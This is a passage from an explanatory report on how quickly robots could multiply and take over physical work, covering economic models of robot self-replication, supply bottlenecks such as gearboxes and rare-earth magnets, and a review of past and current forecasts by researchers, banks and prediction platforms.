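Their study of factories and parts gives a lower range, because building plants would take up much of 2028. They consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. For comparison, if output doubled every year from 54,000, it would reach about 860,000 in 2030.

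These estimates leave out robots that help build more robots. In a surge, their contribution could matter a great deal after the first few waves of production.

### Robots that build robots

In a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots in the world could double once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. Assuming today's physical technology, they use two rough methods, and both give a doubling time of about one year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

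The first method compares the value factories produce each year with the value of their physical capital. In American manufacturing, annual output is about half of physical capital, so if all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. The method then assumes that very capable AI management would speed this up by two to four times. Much of the case for a one-year doubling therefore depends on better management raising productivity by that much, but experiments have so far found much smaller gains.

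The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for another one. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for another in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because building new factories quickly costs more, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

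The result depends heavily on how much work a robot does. A robot that only matches one worker, as in the earlier cost example, takes two and a half years to earn $100,000, even before subtracting upkeep. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method. After discussing how both methods would apply in the real world, they settle on initial doubling times of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

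They expect growth to speed up later, as experience makes robots cheaper to build. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. They think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and other small animals can, but this would require technology that nobody has yet designed.

### Binder's automated economy

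Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses much more detailed data: the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, steelmakers buy ore and electricity, machine makers buy steel, and steelmakers buy machines. Binder added data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then assumed that robots and computers did all the work. He calculated the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

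Suppose a single industry has $100 of factories and machines, which can produce $61 of new ones a year after replacing whatever has worn out. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year and doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.1 years. Binder finds this doubling time for the American economy if labour is free and plants keep their current hours. The table adds his other assumptions one at a time.

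| Assumption | Doubling time, current plant hours | Doubling time, plants open around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New factories and equipment take time to build | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

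The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows in Binder's model. He assumes that a humanoid costs $30,000 and works almost every hour of the year at a human pace, which makes it over four times as productive as the robot in the earlier cost example. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy still doubles in 2.1 years with plants running their current hours, because robots would be only a small part of what it has to build.

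Binder's strongest assumption is that robots can do all the work, including the repairs that people do by feel. He also assumes no new production technology, which makes the estimate more conservative. The person who posted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder online commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen.

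The growth could continue even if robots can't do a few tasks. In his August essay, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people who used to do the other 19 could switch. This assumes they can learn the remaining task. If that task is rewiring old machinery, many would need years of training, though AI guidance could shorten that training.

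### The first few years are slower

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mainly of mines, machine shops and construction. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for that. The second part of Binder's series models the transition from today's economy to the faster-growing one while keeping people's consumption at its current level.

Machinery output doubles within months because so little of today's economy makes machines. Energy, the slowest important sector, takes 2.4 years to double with plants open around the clock and no construction delays. With realistic delays, it takes about four years, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

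Investors wouldn't have to commit much at first. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of national income in automated industry doubles total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% still doubles output in about twelve years, because the automated sector reinvests its own output and soon outgrows the original investment.

The third part of the series assumes that firms can change their methods to suit cheap labour, and finds a doubling time of four to eight months. An automated economy could do without offices and driver's cabs, and build cheap machines that wear out quickly. It could also revive older methods, such as those of 1947 steel mills, which used more workers and less machinery per ton. Binder is fairly confident about doing without offices, but much less sure how cheaply engineers could build short-lived equipment.

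Binder has also estimated how quickly solar power could reproduce itself. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. He calculates that panels and power lines built to last only a year could generate that energy in days, and that even with factories and transport included, the energy supply could double in weeks. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and complicated products such as robots and chips, rather than energy, might limit how fast the economy grows.

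### Gears, magnets and chips

Most parts of a humanoid are already plentiful. For example, manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. But McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* warns that suppliers of many of the most critical and expensive parts are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production.

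Denain and Rivière found that the supply of precision gearboxes is the tightest limit on building humanoids. A motor spins fast but with little force, and the gearbox turns that speed into enough force to lift a limb. They assume each humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, a type used in load-bearing joints such as thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. The supply of a second type of gearbox limits production to the same number.

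If humanoid output doubled every year, it would reach 500,000 in 2030. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to at least quadruple by then, enough for about 2 million humanoids. If humanoid output tripled every year instead, it would require gearboxes for 4.4 million robots in 2030, so suppliers would have to expand much faster. They could, because making gearboxes doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking. A 10- to 30-fold increase in gearbox output is plausible in a surge. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, possibly tripling the number of gearboxes per robot.

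Magnets are more of a political risk. Compact motors use strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes around 90% of them. If each humanoid used 3 kilograms, building 10 million a year would take 30,000 tonnes, very roughly a tenth of current world output. That seems manageable, but China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, and Elon Musk said this affected Optimus production. Export limits could leave robot factories idle in countries without their own magnet industry.

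Binder doubts that chips would be a bottleneck, since data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in the fast-growing economy he models. In a reply to a reader, he said that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that chips could be hidden within a larger sector of the model. He also assumes that matching a human brain takes about one quadrillion calculations a second, though the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. He accepts that if the true figure were a thousand times higher, the need for computing power could seriously slow growth for a time. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed without greatly speeding up chip plants. In the early years, robot makers would also have to compete with data centres for the chips that existing plants can produce.

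### Factories, power and permits

Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and at least two years in most Western countries. Western firms could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 of Tesla's largest plants. That is a huge project for one company but not for the world's car industry.

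Binder assumes each robot would draw about 1 kilowatt. At that rate, 100 million robots working 5,000 hours a year would use 500 terawatt-hours, less than 2% of the world's electricity. Smelting metal, making machines and running the factories where the robots work would use more.

Permits could delay that power for longer than construction does. In his third part, Binder assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory time entirely. But American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Binder replies that a state or country that blocked the robots would lose the investment to a neighbour that allowed them. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation would stop the build-out everywhere, but people in places slower to allow the robots could keep their physical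 jobs for years longer.

### The people needed for the build-out

Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. Most of these jobs need no advanced skills, so firms could train people while the factories were being built. The estimate for running the factories may be low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in a 70,000-square-foot factory. At the same ratio of staff to floor space, the factories would need almost 800,000 people, although larger factories should need fewer people per robot.

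Looking after the robots could take more people than making them. If one attendant can serve ten robots at a time, and each robot runs 5,000 hours a year, 10 million robots would need 2.5 million full-time attendants. If robots became reliable enough for one attendant to serve 60, about 400,000 attendants would be enough. Firms would also need people to install the robots, make the gearboxes and build the power plants, until robots could do those jobs. A rapid build-out could therefore increase the demand for human labour directed by AI for several years before reducing it.

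### Can AI speed up robot design?

AI already helps with parts of robot design. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities reported that a language model had written better rules than human experts for rewarding simulated robots as they learned, on 83% of 29 tasks. In 2025, MIT researchers used a generative AI model to reshape parts of a small jumping robot, which jumped 41% higher than a version they had designed themselves.

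Better designs could also avoid shortages. If AI helped engineers halve the number of scarce gearboxes in each humanoid, today's suppliers could make enough for a million humanoids a year instead of 500,000, without building new plants.

Hardware still takes time to test. Running a new robot hand nonstop for 5,000 hours takes about seven months, however quickly AI designed it. Makers can test many hands at once and use heavier loads to wear them out sooner, but they may still miss faults that appear only after months of ordinary use. If they start mass production before finishing these tests, they could have to replace the hands on a million robots.

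## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Forecasts of when machines could do nearly all physical work range from the 2040s to the next century. Forecasters have often expected products such as driverless cars years too early. More recently, many have underestimated sales of humanoid robots and how quickly robots would learn household tasks.

### Surveys of researchers and economists

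*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that did the work better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged answers gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

Researchers' forecast of when machines could do every occupation has moved a lot. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, when 774 researchers answered the question. Researchers who answered a similar question about all tasks in 2023 gave 2047. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view.

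The 2016 group also predicted when machines would gain particular skills. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models could do this mental task by 2023. They were too optimistic about a manual task, folding laundry, which they expected robots to do as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022. Robots still take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel.

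*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers were that machines could feasibly automate 21.5% of paid human tasks at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Anthropic estimates that robots and language models can now do about 80% of job tasks, which suggests the 60% forecast was too low, although Anthropic counts tasks that machines can do only in special settings.

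A more recent expert panel forecast when AGI would arrive, but its definition of AGI excluded physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated when most of them would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, expected it in 2047.

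Economists expect smaller changes. In a March 2026 survey, they ranked assemblers, machine operators and clerical workers near the bottom for job growth to 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Even if AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is that 55% of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025.

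### Forecasting platforms

Platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of volunteers, who can update them at any time. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032. In Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), forecasters expected a robot that could safely change a baby's nappy unaided to go on sale in July 2041. The nine-year gap fits the evidence that care will be harder to automate than chores.

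Forecasters on a separate prediction market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 67% in January 2025 and 49% that December. Some decline was natural, because a year had passed without such a robot, leaving less time before the deadline.

Metaculus forecasters estimate the chance that a general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will be commercially available for under $20,000 before 2030. Their estimate rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Unitree already sells humanoids for much less, so price is the easier condition to meet, and the forecasters must mostly have become more confident that robots will be able to learn this way.

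Some forecasts of humanoid robot sales are hard to reconcile. The median forecast on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Bank of America's forecasts imply only about 2.4 million sales for all uses between 2026 and 2030. Only 23 people had answered the Metaculus question, so its median deserves little weight. Another Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, had only 19 respondents, whose median forecast for robots doing this unaided was August 2030.

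The professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree about what limits robots. One thought it nearly inevitable that several companies would sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Another pointed out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a great many robots, however capable.

### Banks and market researchers

Banks mostly forecast humanoid robot sales, which are easy to check but are a poor measure of how much work the robots do. Morgan Stanley initially expected sales of 14,000 in China in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 in January and 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web (2026). Chang reports in *China leads the humanoid robot supply chain* that 28,000 would be 133% growth, which implies about 12,000 sales in 2025. The first forecast therefore implied growth of only about 17%.

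Long-range forecasts differ most on household use of humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* predicts more than 1 billion humanoids in use by 2050, with only about 80 million in households, and slow adoption until the mid-2030s. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America predicts 3 billion by 2060, with 62% in homes. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley has kept its forecast of a billion but warns that makers could build too many factories.

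Goldman Sachs originally expected humanoid robots to become economically viable in factories between 2025 and 2028, and for consumers between 2030 and 2035. Goldman Sachs (2024) then quadrupled its forecast for 2035 shipments to 1.4 million. By February 2026 it expected 51,000 shipments that year and 76,000 in 2027, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026). Shipments would have to grow about 44% a year after 2027 to reach 1.4 million in 2035.

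### RethinkX and Rodney Brooks

RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, has made some of the boldest forecasts. Its *Disruption of Labor* says robots will probably do as much total labour as people by the end of the 2030s. RethinkX expects that by 2045 machines will be able to do virtually everything better than people, for a tiny fraction of the cost.

The forecast for the 2030s requires a lot of robots. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If each works 2,000 hours a year, matching their labor would take almost a billion robots working 20 hours a day at full human speed. To build that many humanoids by the end of 2039, makers would have to slightly more than double their output every year.

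RethinkX argues that a new technology takes over within about 15 to 20 years once it is cheaper and better than the old one, as cars did with horses. Brooks counters that the technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use. Both claims can be partly right, because replacing horses on the road took much less time than rebuilding cities around cars. The RethinkX timeline is more plausible for a single market, such as warehouse packing, than for all physical work.

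Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and scores them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he repeated a 2025 prediction that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

Brooks's scoring can make his record look better than it is. Many of his predictions give a "no earlier than" date, so they count as correct even if the event comes decades later. For instance, he predicted in 2018 that no major American city would have driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's passengers already have much of that choice within its service areas. But Brooks argues in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that services like Waymo's don't deliver what companies originally promised, because people still help the cars remotely.

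The first table lists forecasts made or updated in 2025 or 2026, and the second lists older ones with their latest update or result.

| Who and when | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 53 forecasters, October 2025 | When will a reliable and general household robot be developed? | August 2032 (range April 2029 to June 2038) |
| Metaculus, 18 forecasters, October 2025 | When can the public buy a robot that safely changes a nappy unaided? | July 2041 |
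| Prediction market, December 2025 | Will a reliable and general household robot exist before 2030? | 49% |
| Metaculus, 112 forecasters, July 2026 | Will a general-purpose robot that learns from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% |
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters, June 2026 | When will commercial robots be able to build a PC on their own? | August 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, April to May 2026 | When will most panellists agree that AGI exists, for non-physical work? | 2050 (middle half of estimates 2039 to 2065), if before 2100 |
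| RethinkX, June 2026 | What will an hour of robot labour cost? | Under $1 before 2035; under 10 cents before 2045 |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | How many humanoids will ship in China in 2030? | 446,000, up from 262,000 |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | How many humanoids will ship worldwide in 2030? | 1.2 million |

| History: forecast | Who and when | Latest update or result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2138 | 352 AI researchers, 2016 | 2116, from 774 researchers in 2023 |
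| Machines can automate 60% of paid tasks by 2028 | AI conference attendees, 2018 | About 80% of job tasks in some setting, by Anthropic's 2026 estimate |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Brooks, 2018 | Still far below human hands beyond 2036, by his 2025 prediction |
| A robot that helps older people with several physical tasks no earlier than 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | No solid demonstration of even one such task by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
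| 1.4 million humanoids shipped in 2035 | Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 76,000 in 2027, by its February 2026 forecast |

### Mistaking a demonstration for a product

Google's driverless cars were on public roads in 2009. In 2016, Ford promised a fully driverless car for ride-hailing by 2021, but it stopped funding its driverless-car venture in 2022. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's robotaxis still had a person on board or in a car behind.

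In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson, the roboticist who proposed the household challenges, says he couldn't buy a Waymo ride until 2024, 15 years after the first road tests. RethinkX reports that by early 2026 Waymo was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, ten times as many as two years earlier. Early enthusiasts didn't expect such a long wait, and anyone who extrapolated from the slow years of testing would have missed the growth that followed.

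Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has followed a similar course. In 2022, Musk said people could probably buy one "within three to five years", according to Fortune (2025). In January 2025, he told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 that year, but that it would probably manage several thousand. Tesla made a few hundred at most. By March 2026, Musk was aiming for public sales by the end of 2027, the end of his original range, and warning that the rollout would be "agonizingly slow".

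Brooks cites another humanoid company's chief executive, who claimed that the company's robots would be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. If makers double their output every year, they will have built fewer than 2 million worldwide by the end of 2030.

### Leaving out integration

The best-known forecast of automation came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford in 2013. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model and O*NET data to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two".

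Frey and Osborne estimated what technology could do and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, so their study isn't refuted by the United States having about 20 million more jobs in 2023 than in 2013. But many readers took it as a forecast of job losses, which would also have depended on wages, installation costs and new work. For example, the model gave restaurant cooks a 96% probability of being automatable, but this did not account for the cost of fitting a robot into a small kitchen.

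The study also rated whole occupations. In a 2016 OECD working paper, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at how tasks differ among workers in the same occupation, and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

RethinkX makes a similar mistake about costs. It expected humanoid labour to start at $2 to $10 an hour in 2025, and thought each robot's lifetime cost was unlikely to exceed $200,000. Agility's next humanoid is set to cost about twice that over five years, or almost $13 an hour even if it works 120 hours a week. Cheaper humanoids could in theory meet RethinkX's figure, but they can't yet do most of the work.

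Supporting a robot in use can take many people, and a forecaster who looked only at how Waymo's cars drive would have missed this work. Brooks describes three groups who help the cars: agents who talk to passengers, staff who give the cars instructions, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that replies were slow and stationary cars blocked junctions.

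### Extending a trend through a change of method

Holson, by contrast, underestimated how quickly robots would improve. In September 2025, he expected that it would be a year to a year and a half before robots could do his hardest household tasks. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months. Holson had assumed that tasks such as inserting a key would need a sense of touch. Instead, developers trained the robot on more demonstrations and put cameras close to its fingers. The cameras let it estimate force from how objects and the rubber on its fingers bent.

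He has since cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He still expects reliability and safety to take a long time, and says each step toward handling new situations seems to need about ten times as much data. When Holson set a harder second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, robots had left several of the original challenges unclaimed, including peeling an orange without a tool and putting a key in a lock with the same hand that had caught it.

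Market researchers made a bigger error. In April 2025, *Humanoid Robots: Large opportunity but limited uptake* forecast shipments of just over 40,000 humanoids in 2032, a number makers are on course to pass in 2026. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) now forecasts more than 700,000 a year by 2035. It adds that firms are not yet using humanoids as workers at scale, so the cautious forecasters may still be right about how much work the robots will do.

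Some forecasts have since been too high. Bank of America forecast 90,000 shipments in 2026, well above the 54,000 that makers are on course to ship. Forrester was more cautious, predicting in *Predictions 2026* that only "a few" humanoids would get paid to do useful work that year. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 in the first half, but Forrester's forecast can't be scored because nobody has reported how many of them did such work, and "a few" is too vague.

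Experts can also underestimate AI progress over a few months. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours. Anthropic's 40-year projection for robot costs could also prove too slow, because it extends a price trend from an era when robots needed far more programming for each task.

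### If AI automates research early

AI that could do its own research would speed up some parts of robotics much more than others. Suppose a repair robot needs six years of software research, followed by three years of hardware testing and factory construction. If AI triples the speed of the research, the total falls from nine years to five. Even if the research took no time, the testing and construction would still take three years.

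Forecasts of what robots can do should therefore change more than forecasts of how many there will be. The median date for a robot that can build a PC could move years earlier if the missing piece is better control software. A billion working humanoids would still need factories, parts and electricity. Denain and Rivière allow for a sudden leap in robot abilities by the end of 2027. Even then, the output they consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030 is only about two to three and a half times what yearly doubling would give.

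Few forecasts of physical work explicitly include the possibility that AI will speed up its own progress. METR (2025) reports on a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that covers the chance of AI tripling that pace. The institute later devoted a whole round to the subject in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Both concern AI development rather than robots. Bank of America bases its case for humanoids on ageing workforces, labour shortages and cheaper parts. RethinkX says its 2045 forecast holds even if individual robots don't have full AGI. Binder and Forethought do assume AI that can do the thinking. They estimate how fast an automated economy could then grow, but they don't forecast when that AI will arrive.

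In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, two forecasters debate when AI could sustain itself without human labour, which would require robots to do the physical work. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. One of Lee's reasons is that today's humanoid robots are much worse than people at handling objects. If better software can make up for crude hands, as it did on several of Holson's tasks, Cotra's timeline becomes more plausible. If robots need new kinds of hands and touch sensors that last for years, faster AI research would help design them, but manufacturers would still have to build and test them.
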